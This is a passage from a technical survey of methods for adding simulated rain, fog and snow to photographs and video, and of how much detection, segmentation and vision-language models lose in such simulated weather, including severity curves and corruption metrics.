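The method also has no setting for the amount of rain, because the network could not learn from the nuScenes tags how 5 mm an hour differs from 50. It needs rainy photographs for training, and KITTI and Cityscapes contain none, so Tremblay and colleagues could not train a generator on either dataset.

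### Physical rain on a translated photograph

To regain control over the rainfall rate, Tremblay and colleagues combined the two approaches. CycleGAN first makes the street look wet, and their physical program then adds haze and streaks. The translated photograph is darker than the original, so the program estimates weaker sunlight and darker surroundings and draws duller haze and streaks to match. The program works on an enlarged copy of the translated image because most streaks would be thinner than a pixel at CycleGAN's output size of 448 × 256 pixels.

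The user can set the rate of falling rain in this hybrid, but not the wetness of the road. The street is as wet at 0 mm an hour as at 200 mm. A curve of detector scores against rainfall therefore shows only how streaks and haze affect detection on a street that is already wet. The drop in score from the clear photograph to the hybrid at 0 mm combines the effect of the wet look with that of every fault in the translation, including the blur. Testers who use the hybrid should report that drop separately.

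### Editing by text instruction

Most newer editors are diffusion models. During training, a program mixes an image with random noise,

noisy image = α · image + σ · noise,

where α shrinks and σ grows from step to step until only noise is left. The network learns to recover the clean image from the noisy one. To create a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. If the training images have captions, the network also learns to steer this process towards a description, such as "a street in heavy snow".

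A tester needs to add snow to a particular street photograph that already has labels, rather than generate a new snowy scene. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this. One model writes a description of the photograph, and a language model changes a single attribute in it, such as the weather. The program then runs the diffusion process backwards to find the noise from which the network would recreate the original photograph. Starting from this noise, the network generates the image again with the changed description. To preserve the layout, the program copies internal features from the recreated original into the edited version and uses an add-on network, ControlNet, to keep the result consistent with the existing pixel labels.

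Without such restraints, an edit tends to spread. Yin and colleagues found that an instruction to change the colour of one object also altered details around it or left artefacts along its edges, which they call "edits leakage". They reduce it with a mask that confines the edit to the chosen object. A mask helps less with weather, because rain is supposed to change the road, the sky and the surface of every car, and which changes count as part of the rain depends on the network.

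Commercial editors hide these steps. The tester uploads a photograph and asks for heavy rain and a wet road. The tester needs no training data or camera measurements, but "heavy" doesn't specify a rainfall rate, so the same prompt can produce a drizzle in one photograph and a cloudburst in another. A provider may also replace its editor at any time, so testers who want repeatable results should archive the altered images as well as the prompts.

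### Video models of 2025 and 2026

An image editor treats each frame of a video separately, so a puddle may change shape from one frame to the next. The edited video is therefore unsuitable for testing a system that tracks objects. Three recent diffusion-based systems instead generate whole clips, and they differ mainly in how their developers worked around the lack of matching pairs.

In *Controllable Weather Synthesis and Removal with Video Diffusion Models* (2025), Lin, Wang and colleagues trained WeatherWeaver on pairs of scenes with and without weather, drawn from three sources. They rendered 20,800 pairs of clips in a video-game engine, which offers exact control over the weather but looks artificial. They also generated about 1.1 million pairs of still images from captions with and without weather. They used both sets to train a model that removes weather, then applied it to 4,600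 online clips of real storms. Each cleaned clip became the input and the original clip the target, so WeatherWeaver learned to add weather from footage of real storms. Without the rendered clips, the system lost precise control over the effects. Without the generated stills, it sometimes failed to add rain, and without the real storms, its output looked less realistic.

WeatherWeaver has separate strength settings for cloud, fog, falling rain, falling snow, puddles and lying snow. A tester can thus wet the road without adding falling rain and find out which of the two causes a detector's errors. However, the settings have no physical unit, so fog at strength 0.5 does not correspond to a known visibility in metres. The values for the rendered clips come from the game engine, and those for the real storms were estimated by a vision-language model, which takes images and answers in text. Lin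 and colleagues also report that the system performs poorly on night scenes and can process only fairly short clips. They add that it does not always preserve text and faces, so a digit on a speed-limit sign could change and make the image's label wrong.

*AutoAWG* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained its generator on bad weather from nuScenes and from ACDC, a dataset of 4,006 real driving photographs in fog, rain, snow and at night. ACDC provided only still images, so each photograph was turned into a 45-frame clip by cropping it more and more tightly around the vanishing point, where the parallel lines of the road seem to meet. The result resembles a drive forward, but a pedestrian and the wall behind them grow at the same rate, and snowflakes hang in the air. Since nuScenes has no snow or fog, the training data contained no footage of falling snow. A developer who wants to compare simulated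 results with ACDC's real photographs should also avoid a generator trained on them, since the comparison would be partly circular.

AutoAWG guides the generator with a depth map, a rough sketch and a detailed line drawing, all extracted from the original frames. Hu and colleagues tested how each one affects the result. They used a classifier to check whether a frame showed the intended weather, and a standard detector, YOLO11X, to check whether people and vehicles were still recognisable.

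| Guidance | Frames showing the intended weather | Detector's mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Depth map only | 100% | 52.5 |
| Line drawing only | 56% | 65.2 |
| All three drawings, whole image | 54% | 66.7 |
| AutoAWG | 95% | 65.9 |

Loose guidance produced convincing weather but damaged the objects, and tightening it to protect them suppressed the weather. AutoAWG comes close to the best value in both columns by using the detailed lines only for people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs, and by removing the sky from the sketch. It also gives errors on these objects extra weight during training. However, a label can depend on more than shape. For example, a line drawing of a traffic light does not show whether the light is red or green.

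*RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learned the look of bad weather from 7,000 real driving clips. An image editor removed the weather from the first frame of each storm clip, and a video model extended the change to the rest of the clip. RealWeather then learned to turn the cleared clips back into the real storm clips. Because the cleared clips lacked glare and motion blur, the early model treated bright sunlight as weather when given real clear-day video. Ning and colleagues therefore used the model to produce better clear versions of the same storm clips and continued training on those. The finished system draws moving windscreen wipers and spray from tyres, which the rule-based programs leave out. Users control it through text and cannot specify where a puddle or a patch of snow should lie.

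Ning and colleagues also rewarded the system for preserving the scene. A separate segmentation model, SAM3, segmented the lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the input and the output, and the reward was the intersection over union of the two sets of masks. This training raised the average overlap from 0.54 to 0.69. An overlap of 0.69 could still include visible changes to the scene, although some of the mismatch may come from SAM3's own errors.

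The system received no weather instruction during this reward training. Ning and colleagues explain that bad weather makes objects harder for SAM3 to find, so the overlap between clear and stormy video is unreliable. The reward therefore never directly checks whether a pedestrian is still there in heavy snow, the case a tester cares about most.

### How realistic are the images?

Tremblay and colleagues asked 67 people to rate the realism of rain in 42 images on a five-point scale. Six were real photographs, and six came from each method of adding rain, including three older programs. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings averaged 0.77 for real rain, 0.68 for CycleGAN, 0.52 for the hybrid and 0.44 for the physical program alone. The best of the older programs averaged 0.30.

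In a follow-up, 52 of the same people said that CycleGAN conveyed wetness and the physical program conveyed falling rain. Yet adding physical streaks to CycleGAN's images lowered the images' score from 0.68 to 0.52. People apparently found a wet street without visible drops more believable than one with simulated streaks. This makes some sense, since the real rainy photographs in nuScenes show no streaks either. Based on these results, a tester who wants the most believable image would choose a different method from one who wants to know what happens at 50 mm of rain an hour.

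Newer generative editors have widened the gap in appearance between their images and those made by rule-based methods. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues at Advai, a company that tests AI systems, compared four commercial or openly available editors with two rule-based software libraries, imgaug and albumentations. They used each method to add fog, rain, snow and night to each of 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC. Three vision-language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the results. They could accept an image only if the weather looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

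The judges accepted 94.8% of the images from the best editor, Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit Plus, and 26.3% of those from the better library, imgaug. The table gives acceptance rates by condition. The rain figure for albumentations is calculated from its other scores.

| Images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 99% | 93% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 98% | 93% | 93% | 96% |
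| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 87% | 86% | 96% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 92% | 82% | 86% | 84% |
| albumentations | 64% | 17% | 3% | 13% |

Rule-based fog did far better than the other rule-based effects, probably because fog mostly reduces contrast. A tester should check each condition separately, because an editor can handle one well and another badly. The judges accepted 93% of the snow scenes from the fourth editor, Flux Kontext, but only 18% of its night scenes, which were often so dark that the street disappeared.

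These results concern two general-purpose libraries, which do not account for distance. Ruck and colleagues conclude that such libraries are unsuitable for safety-critical tests that need realism. They did not test Foggy Cityscapes or the physical rain program, so their data do not support the same conclusion about either.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o but only 0.37 between Claude and Gemini. Gemini accepted 99% of the real photographs and 44% of the altered ones. With Gemini as the only judge, Qwen's rate would have been 85% and imgaug's 1%. The order of the four editors stayed the same whichever judges Ruck and colleagues included, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage. No people rated the images,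 and it is unclear whether Gemini was too strict or detected traces of editing that the other judges missed.

The table also doesn't establish that Qwen's snow is as realistic as real snow, because the judges assessed the two differently. They saw each edited image next to its original and had to check both the weather and the content, but they saw each real photograph alone and checked only the weather. Ruck and colleagues add that editors may exaggerate the weather. A real photograph labelled "rain" sometimes shows a drizzle that a judge hardly notices, while an editor asked for heavy rain produces a downpour. An edited image can therefore pass as rain more easily than a real photograph and still be too severe a test for an ordinary wet day.

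When the judges rejected an image from imgaug, unrealistic appearance was the sole reason in 97.5% of cases. For GPT-Image-1 and Qwen, the sole reason was usually a change to the scene (74% and 67% of rejections, respectively), but the judges rejected images from these two much less often. Each method received about 480 judgements, and a changed scene was the sole objection in roughly 50 of them for GPT-Image-1 (about one in ten) and 17 for Qwen (about one in thirty). The true rates may be higher, since a vision-language model can easily overlook a missing pedestrian who was only a few pixels tall.

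Ruck and colleagues did not run a detector or any other perception model on the images, so they did not test whether more realistic images better predict performance in real weather.

### What a wrong label does to the score

If an editor adds rain to a photograph with four labelled pedestrians and erases one of them, a perfect detector finds the remaining three. The scoring program counts the fourth as missed, so the average precision is 0.75 instead of 1. If the editor instead keeps all four and adds a fifth, the detector finds all five, but the scoring program counts the unlabelled one as a false detection. If the detector is most confident about that one, the precision after each labelled pedestrian, in order of confidence, is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and the average precision is 0.68. Both scores make the detector look weak in rain, although it made no mistake.

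Redrawing can also make a test too easy. If the network replaces a blurred figure at the roadside with a crisp, typical pedestrian, the label is still correct, but the pedestrian is easier to detect than the real one would be. These errors affect absolute scores, such as "this detector finds 90% of pedestrians in rain", more than comparisons between detectors, because every detector is tested on the same altered images.

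An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether a detector scores poorly because of the weather or because the generator distorted the objects. They regenerated the nuScenes validation frames in normal, rainy and night conditions, kept the original labels and ran a detector on the results. It scored 35.5 mAP on the original frames, 33.8 on those from AutoAWG and 18.2 on those from an older generator, MagicDrive-V2. Hu and colleagues treat a small drop as a sign that the generator preserved the objects. Researchers running a weather test would attribute the same drop to the weather, and from the 18.2 alone they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

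One way to separate the effect of the rain from the effect of the redrawing is to have the generator also redraw each clear photograph without adding weather. Suppose a detector scores 60 mAP on the originals, 55 on the redrawn clear copies and 45 on the rainy copies. About 5 points of the loss then come from the redrawing and 10 from the rain. This split is approximate, because adding rain requires larger changes than redrawing a dry street and may damage the objects more.

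Testers also need to know which labelled objects the fog hides completely. With rule-based fog, they can work this out from each object's distance. If visibility is 150 metres, for example, they can mark every label beyond that distance as hidden and report those objects separately. A generative editor doesn't provide a visibility distance, so a person or another model has to check the image.

### Filtering, calibration and human limits

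Yin and colleagues discard images that score badly on automatic quality measures and use a separate segmentation model to exclude damaged regions from the scoring. This filtering takes little effort, but it can remove the hardest cases along with the faulty ones, because a model can miss a pedestrian whether the editor erased the person or the snow hid them. If a filter removes 10% of pedestrians, and a detector would have found 40% of those and 80% of the others, the reported detection rate is 80% when it should be 76%. Testers should therefore state how much the filter removed and, if possible, have people inspect a sample of the rejected images.

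Filters also need to measure both how well an altered image preserves the scene and how realistic its weather looks, because an editor that hardly changes a photograph will pass any check for missing objects. In the comparison by Ning and colleagues, the general video editor Wan2.1-VACE preserved the structure of the scenes best but came last for realistic weather.

People can find invented or erased pedestrians that the filters miss. A tester might show 200 altered images to annotators who have not seen the originals, ask them to draw a box around every pedestrian, and compare the boxes with the existing labels. An extra box suggests that the editor invented a pedestrian, and a missing box suggests that the editor erased one or the weather hid one. Checking the original image usually shows which. If 3 of the 200 images have an invented or erased pedestrian, the rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence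 interval from about 0.3% to 4.3%. That error rate may be low enough to measure a 20-point drop in a vision model's score, but not a 2-point drop.

The tester can also use the same annotators to set an upper limit on the strength of the weather, by increasing the fog step by step and noting when people begin to miss pedestrians. If the model misses a pedestrian before that point, the miss is the model's failure, because the image still contains enough information to find the person. After that point, a miss shows only that the camera image was not enough. The limit depends on the viewing conditions, since an annotator who studies a still image for a minute will find more than a driver who has half a second.

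None of this shows whether the weather has a realistic strength. For that, the tester needs real photographs to compare with. Ruck and colleagues made such a comparison with networks that turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. For each condition, they calculated the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the embeddings of real photographs. The distance of an altered image with embedding x from, say, real fog is

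d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Ruck and colleagues measured each altered image's distance from the average foggy photograph, scaled by how much real foggy photographs vary in each direction. They then subtracted the image's distance from all bad-weather photographs taken together, to cancel out what every street scene has in common. With embeddings from a network named CLIP, the average scores were 46.5 for GPT-Image-1, 53.7 for Qwen and 201.5 for imgaug, where lower is better. Real photographs that they had kept out of the calculation scored between 0.2 and 3.2.

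A tester could use this distance for calibration by generating several strengths of fog and keeping the one closest to real fog. The distance may be less reliable for night scenes, however. Every method's night images were at least 65 times as far from real night photographs as other real night photographs were, even though the judges accepted 96% of those from the two best editors. Ruck and colleagues suspect that the embeddings mostly capture overall colour and brightness. A close match also shows only that the generated weather resembles the weather in the reference photographs, which may differ from the weather in the city where the customer drives. An edited image can also be close to the average foggy street even if the edit removed a pedestrian.

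### Tests without labels

Metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs relate to each other as expected, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either. For a network that steers a car, the relation might be that adding rain to a photograph changes the steering angle by no more than 2 degrees. If the network steers 4 degrees to the left on the clear photograph and 11 degrees on the rainy copy, at least one of those angles is wrong. For an object detector, the relation might be that every box in the clear photograph has a counterpart in the rainy copy with an overlap of at least 0.5.

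Because these tests need no annotations, a developer can run them on every hour of video that its cars have recorded, not only on a few thousand labelled images. However, they measure consistency instead of accuracy. A detector that misses the same cyclist in both the clear and the rainy image passes, while one that misses the cyclist in the clear image but finds them in the rainy one may fail a strict version of the test. The two outputs also should not always be equal. A car should slow down in dense fog, so a sensible test would require its speed in fog to be no higher than in clear weather.

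Metamorphic tests depend on label preservation as much as ordinary tests do. If the generative model erases a cyclist, the detector's boxes should change, but the test reports that change as a fault. When the footage is unlabelled, a tester has no annotations to check the altered image against, only the detector's own output on the original. Someone therefore needs to inspect a sample of the reported faults before counting them.

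## How much performance do models lose in simulated weather?

Published losses in simulated weather range from almost nothing to about 90% of a model's clear-weather score, and the choice of test explains much of that range. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2020) added ImageNet-C snow to street scenes, and the segmentation network PSPNet retained 11% of its mIoU. Yin and colleagues used a diffusion model to add weather to photographs of everyday objects, and a PSPNet retained 92%. A loss figure is therefore of little use without a description of the photographs and the type and strength of the weather.

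### Street scenes in 2019 and 2020

Michaelis and colleagues created the benchmarks PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C by applying the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, at five severities each, to the test photographs of PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes. The table gives the scores of Faster R-CNN trained only on unaltered photographs.

| Photographs | Unaltered | Corrupted | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
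| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The score of 12.2 is an average over 75 altered versions of each street photograph. Only 20 of those versions show snow, frost, fog or added brightness, and the rest show noise, blur and digital effects. The loss of two thirds on Cityscapes therefore does not measure how bad weather affects a detector in traffic.

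Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects. PASCAL VOC's scoring rule is also more lenient towards slightly misplaced boxes. COCO and Cityscapes share the stricter rule, so the gap between their results (50% and 33%) is better evidence that street scenes are harder.

The same detector's results on Foggy Cityscapes are more informative about weather, because the simulated fog in that dataset thickens with distance. At a visibility of about 150 metres, the detector's mAP fell from 36.4 to 18.7.

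Kamann and Rother tested segmentation networks on the 500 validation photographs of Cityscapes and reported the results for each weather effect separately. The networks had trained only on clear images. The table gives the mIoU of four of the networks, averaged over five severity levels.

| Network | Clear | Fog | Spatter | Frost | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ (Xception-71) | 78.6 | 64.1 | 50.4 | 20.2 | 18.8 |
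| GSCNN | 80.9 | 67.9 | 47.3 | 32.6 | 12.4 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 34.4 | 42.7 | 16.2 | 8.4 |
| ICNet | 65.9 | 27.3 | 30.5 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

DeepLabv3+ retained 82% of its score in fog and 24% in snow. The fog was the uniform ImageNet-C kind, so the 82% does not reliably indicate performance on a foggy road. The snow scores are so low that the networks were useless on most of the snowy images, although the street may still have been visible. Michaelis and colleagues show a photograph in which Faster R-CNN misses objects that a person can still see clearly through the added snow.

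### Losses at known rainfall rates

Tremblay and colleagues used their physical rain program to test algorithms for three tasks at rainfall rates from 0 to 200 mm an hour. They ran six detectors on 7,481 KITTI photographs, six segmentation networks on 2,995 Cityscapes photographs, and two depth estimators on 4,449 nuScenes photographs.

In simulated rain of 200 mm an hour, every detector lost at least 12% of its clear-weather score. R-FCN, SSD and MX-RCNN did worst, apparently losing 25% to 30%. The segmentation networks lost almost 60% in strong rain, and ESPNet, one of the three best in clear weather, lost 85%. Depth error grew roughly in proportion to the rainfall and reached three times its clear-weather value.

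The paper's abstract reports a sixfold increase in depth error, compared with threefold for physical rain alone. The difference seems to come from the hybrid images, in which CycleGAN makes the street look wet before the rain is added. At the same rainfall rate, depth error was 80% to 100% higher on these images than with physical rain alone, and a 100% rise would turn a threefold increase into a sixfold one.

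Images that CycleGAN altered to show wet streets, with no raindrops added, lowered the performance of the detector YOLOv2 about as much as physically simulated rain of 100 mm an hour. Part of that loss may come from the blur that CycleGAN adds to the whole picture. The same images barely affected the depth estimator, so an image fault or weather effect that severely harms one task can be nearly harmless in another.

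The gap between the 12% loss in detection and the 60% loss in segmentation overstates how much the tasks themselves differ. Tremblay and colleagues assumed a longer exposure for Cityscapes than for KITTI, so drops falling at the same speed left streaks two and a half times as long in the segmentation test. The detection score was also lenient because it averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and at the lowest threshold a box that barely overlaps a car still counts as correct.

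### Foundation models and familiar corruptions

All the networks above date from 2020 or earlier. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that is trained on a very broad collection of images and can be adapted to different tasks. *DINOv3* (2025) describes one that learned from images without labels. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the network's output for ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested the classifier on altered ones. They report that DINOv3 was the most robust to ImageNet-C of the models they compared, which included models trained with labels or captions.

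*LAION-C* (2025) disputes what such a result means, arguing that ImageNet-C no longer lies outside the training distribution of models trained on the web. ImageNet-C was designed to test models on distortions absent from their training data, which was a reasonable assumption in 2019, when most models learned from ImageNet alone. Web-scale collections such as LAION-400M, with about 400 million captioned images, contain many pictures that are blurred, noisy or compressed in much the same way, and *LAION-C* shows examples from both sources side by side. It proposes six artificial distortions, at five strengths each, that are too strange to occur often online.

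This is a serious objection to using ImageNet-C as evidence about unforeseen shifts. It matters less to the company that wants to sell its pedestrian detector in a rainy city, because the company expects rain and needs a model that has already learned from a million rainy photographs. For the company, the problem with the ImageNet-C score is that most of it concerns noise, blur and compression. The *LAION-C* distortions would not help either, since they were designed not to look like weather.

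Yin and colleagues' results are closer to what the company needs. They tested thirteen segmentation models, published between 2017 and 2024, on photographs that a diffusion model had edited to show snow, rain or fog. Their baseline was a redrawn copy of each photograph without added weather. Redrawing alone lowered mIoU by an average of 1.2 points on the PASCAL VOC photographs.

| Model | PASCAL VOC, redrawn | PASCAL VOC, weather | COCO, redrawn | COCO, weather |
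|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet (2017) | 76.1 | 70.0 | 35.5 | 30.3 |
| Mask2Former (2022) | 87.5 | 85.3 | 45.1 | 38.5 |
| CATSeg (2024) | 93.7 | 91.6 | 50.6 | 44.6 |
| Average of all thirteen | 83.2 | 79.6 | 43.9 | 37.5 |

CATSeg is an open-vocabulary model, which accepts class names as text instead of working from a fixed list. It retained 98% of its score on PASCAL VOC and 88% on COCO, which has far more classes to confuse.

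Models would probably lose more performance on a real street than these results show. Yin and colleagues kept only photographs in which the largest object fills more than a fifth of the frame, whereas a pedestrian 50 metres from a car's camera fills a tiny part of it. Their filter for damaged regions also excluded pixels where a reference model's error was more than twice its usual value for that class, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

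### Drones and crowds in 2026

Drones and people in crowds, like distant pedestrians, each cover only a few pixels. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested YOLO detectors on computer-generated drone scenes, each shown in both clear and bad weather. Snow lowered mAP by an average of 8.1 points and fog by 6.2. Rain had a moderate effect, and falling leaves had almost none.

The share of drones that the detectors missed rose by 15.8 points in snow and 12.7 in fog, much more than mAP fell. The two measures treat weak detections differently. Suppose a detector's confidence in a drone falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in fog. Average precision depends on how the boxes rank by confidence, so it stays the same as long as the drone still ranks above the false alarms. But if the system reports only boxes with a confidence above 0.5, it misses the drone. A developer who knows the threshold of the finished product should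 therefore measure both mAP and the share of drones missed at that threshold.

Weather made the drones too faint for the detectors to find, but the share of false detections hardly changed, at least in these scenes. Reflections from wet asphalt might well add false detections, but the simulated skies contain no asphalt.

*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested 26 crowd-counting models on 2,432 photographs with 23 corruptions at three strengths. Haze that thickens with distance raised the average counting error by 84%. At that rate, a model that is off by 60 people in clear photographs would be off by about 110 in haze. Cast shadows raised the average error by only 11.5%. Across haze, rain, snow and shadows, the average increase was about 46%, ranging from 20% for one model to 98% for another.

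Hasan and Peng matched the contrast and colour of their rain and snow to photographs of real bad weather, which makes extreme settings less likely, but they still describe the benchmark as a controlled stress test. Four of their models mark each person's position, so the researchers could distinguish misses from false detections. Over all 23 corruptions, recall (the share of people found) fell by 0.052 on average, while precision (the share of marks that were correct) fell by 0.013. As in the drone test, the corruptions mostly made these models miss people.

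### Models that take questions in words

Vision-language models add another source of error, because they must work out what a question refers to before they can find it. *WeatherReasonSeg* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adding fog, rain and snow to photographs from ReasonSeg. Each photograph comes with an indirect request, such as one for the thing in the picture that a tired person could use, and the model must mark the pixels of the right object. The score is the average IoU per image. The three values in each table cell are for light, moderate and heavy weather on the test photographs.

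| Model | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-Zero-7B | 57.5 | 53.9 / 50.9 / 49.9 | 54.0 / 51.5 / 47.8 | 53.1 / 45.7 / 45.7 |
| Seg-R1 | 55.3 | 46.9 / 47.8 / 43.4 | 43.9 / 46.6 / 41.5 | 37.7 / 44.2 / 35.4 |
| LISA-7B | 48.7 | 41.8 / 40.7 / 39.4 | 41.4 / 39.2 / 38.7 | 41.0 / 37.4 / 36.6 |
| Grounded-SAM | 21.3 | 18.5 / 16.1 / 12.8 | 16.4 / 14.8 / 12.2 | 16.2 / 13.5 / 11.7 |

In heavy snow, Seg-Zero retained 79% of its score, LISA 75%, Seg-R1 64% and Grounded-SAM 55%. Heavy snow was the hardest condition for all four models.

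In Du and colleagues' results, Seg-R1's score rises from light to moderate weather in fog, rain and snow, including on the validation photographs. This contradicts their claim that performance falls steadily as the weather gets worse. LISA loses 6.9 points in light fog and only 2.4 more between light and heavy fog. Perhaps the "light" setting is already strong, or these models react to even mild processing of the image. Testing a version with the effect set close to zero would help to distinguish these explanations.

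The main finding of *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) was that models often give plausible answers to driving questions without relying on the picture. The paper introduced DriveBench, a test built from 200 selected video frames with questions about what is on the road, what will happen next and what the car should do. DriveBench covers 17 settings, including clean images, corrupted images and no image at all, according to *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025).

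A model can retain 100% of its performance in simulated weather without being able to see anything. In the older dataset from which DriveBench took its frames, "going straight" is the right answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour. A model that always chooses this answer scores 78.6% in sunshine, in fog and with a black image. DriveBench therefore uses frames with a more even spread of answers.

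Models can answer some questions correctly without the image, so testers can correct for this by measuring the score without an image and subtracting it. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in clear weather, 84% in fog and 78% without an image. Dividing the fog score by the clear-weather score gives a retained performance of 93%. But the image adds 12 points in clear weather and only 6 in fog, so the model has lost half of what it gained from the image.

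DriveBench dates from January 2025, and developers have released several generations of vision-language models since, so its results for particular models are out of date. The comparison with a missing image is still just as necessary when testing newer models.

### Why performance falls

Fog makes distant objects faint. In the earlier example of a dark coat in front of a wall, fog with a visibility of 150 metres reduces the difference in brightness at 100 metres from 40 levels to about 5. A network's first layers respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, so their response to the edge of the coat shrinks to about 14% of its strength in clear air. Training only on clear days does little to make a network treat such a weak response as part of a person.

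Simulated fog probably understates this problem. The fog formula weakens everything in the clear photograph, including the random noise from the camera's sensor. If that noise is about 4 brightness levels, it shrinks to about half a level at 100 metres, and the coat stands out from the noise almost as well as it did in the clear photograph. In real fog, the sensor adds its noise after the fog has weakened the light, so the coat differs from its background by 5 levels while the noise is still about 4.

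Models lose the most performance on small objects, which cover few pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a pedestrian half a metre wide is 50 pixels across at a distance of 20 metres and 10 pixels across at 100 metres. A rain streak three pixels wide hides 6% of the nearer person's width and 30% of the farther one's. The farther person also stands behind more haze. Tremblay and colleagues found that distant objects were more likely to disappear in their test images.

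Streaks, flakes and ice crystals also cover fine texture and add edges. Kamann and Rother found that effects that destroy texture, such as snow and frost, usually reduced performance more than those that partly preserve it. They connect this with earlier evidence that image classifiers rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape. The comparison is inexact because level 3 snow and level 3 fog may not be equally strong.

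How much a corruption visibly changes an image is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. Michaelis and colleagues measured how much each of fifteen corruptions altered the pixel values of PASCAL VOC photographs. The detector tended to keep slightly more of its performance under corruptions that changed the pixels more (correlation 0.45). Fog and brightness changes alter almost every pixel but leave most outlines intact, while one kind of noise alters few pixels and does great harm. Testers who judge severity by how different an image looks may therefore choose the wrong settings.

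Pixel-level tasks can fail where detection still works, because a detector can place a box after recognising only parts of an object. If snow breaks up the image of a car and a segmentation network labels only 70% of its pixels correctly, the IoU for that car is at most 0.70, but a detector that recognises the two bumpers can still draw a nearly perfect box. The mIoU also weights a rare class such as bicycles the same as the road, so missing a few bicycles can lower it noticeably.

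This explanation does not fit Seg-Zero, which first draws a box around the object in question and then uses a separate network to mark its pixels. Du and colleagues also scored the boxes alone. In heavy snow, the box score fell from 59.3 to 48.0 (81% retained) and the pixel score from 57.5 to 45.7 (79% retained). Most of Seg-Zero's loss therefore occurred when it chose and located the object, before the second network marked any pixels.

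### Severity curves and breaking points

A severity curve plots a model's score against the strength of the weather. The results of Michaelis and colleagues give four points on this curve for Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes.

| Visibility | mAP | Retained |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 36.4 | 100% |
| 600 m | 30.2 | 83% |
| 300 m | 25.1 | 69% |
| 150 m | 18.7 | 51% |

The average score over the three foggy versions is 24.7, or 68% of the clear score, but the loss varies with the thickness of the fog. The score falls by half in the thickest fog and by 17% at a visibility of 600 metres, which few drivers would consider dangerous.

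The curve has no sudden drop, so the lowest acceptable visibility depends on how much of its score the detector must retain. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives a limit of about 540 metres if the developer requires 80%, and about 220 metres if 60% is enough. These limits apply to a detector from 2019, and a newer one would have to be measured separately.

Other curves drop suddenly, but an average doesn't show the drop. The next table shows two hypothetical detectors with the same average retained performance.

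| Visibility | 600 m | 300 m | 150 m | 100 m | 50 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Detector B | 88% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 4% | 70% |

Detector B is the better choice for a car that stops whenever visibility falls below 100 metres, but it would detect almost nothing in thicker fog.

Some testers also measure how much the score varies. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores across fog levels divided by their mean. In its tests, detectors trained only on clear images scored lower in fog, and their scores varied more. The invented detectors A and B have coefficients of 0.20 and 0.47. B's higher coefficient is a warning, but it does not show at which visibility B fails. The coefficient should be reported with the mean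 score, because a detector that finds almost nothing at any fog level could have a coefficient near zero.

A curve with only a few points can also show the breaking point in the wrong place. On the test photographs of *WeatherReasonSeg*, Seg-Zero scored 53.1, 45.7 and 45.7 in light, moderate and heavy snow, so the break appears to fall between light and moderate. On the validation photographs it scored 53.2, 52.0 and 45.9, which suggests a break between moderate and heavy. The model and the snow program were the same, so the difference comes from the photographs. Before quoting a breaking point, a tester should try more snow strengths around the apparent drop and check that it stays in the same place on a second set of images.

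The weather software can also cause a false break in the performance curve, as when ImageNet-C's spatter switches from water to mud. Plotting performance against rainfall in millimetres an hour or visibility in metres is safer, provided that the software changes only the quantity it is meant to change.

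## Do models with better held-out accuracy also do better in simulated weather?

Models with better held-out accuracy usually do better in simulated weather if the difference in accuracy is large. A network that labels 90% of clear photographs correctly will almost certainly beat one that labels 60% correctly when both are tested in simulated fog. If the figures are 76.0% and 75.8%, held-out accuracy is nearly useless for predicting which will do better. Occasionally, a network that ranks near the top in clear weather ranks near the bottom in simulated snow or rain.

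A model can do "better" in simulated weather by scoring higher than other models, by losing less from its own clear-weather score, or by outscoring models with the same held-out accuracy. A company choosing a detector for a rainy city mainly needs to know which model scores highest. If it already has a model, it can use the size of the loss to judge whether weather is a particular weakness of that model. The comparison with equally accurate models matters most to researchers who want to know whether their new training method does more than raise accuracy in general.

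### Corruption error, relative corruption error and effective robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich compare models in bad conditions by their corruption error. Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a model labels wrongly under corruption c at severity s. Then

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the model / [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for AlexNet.

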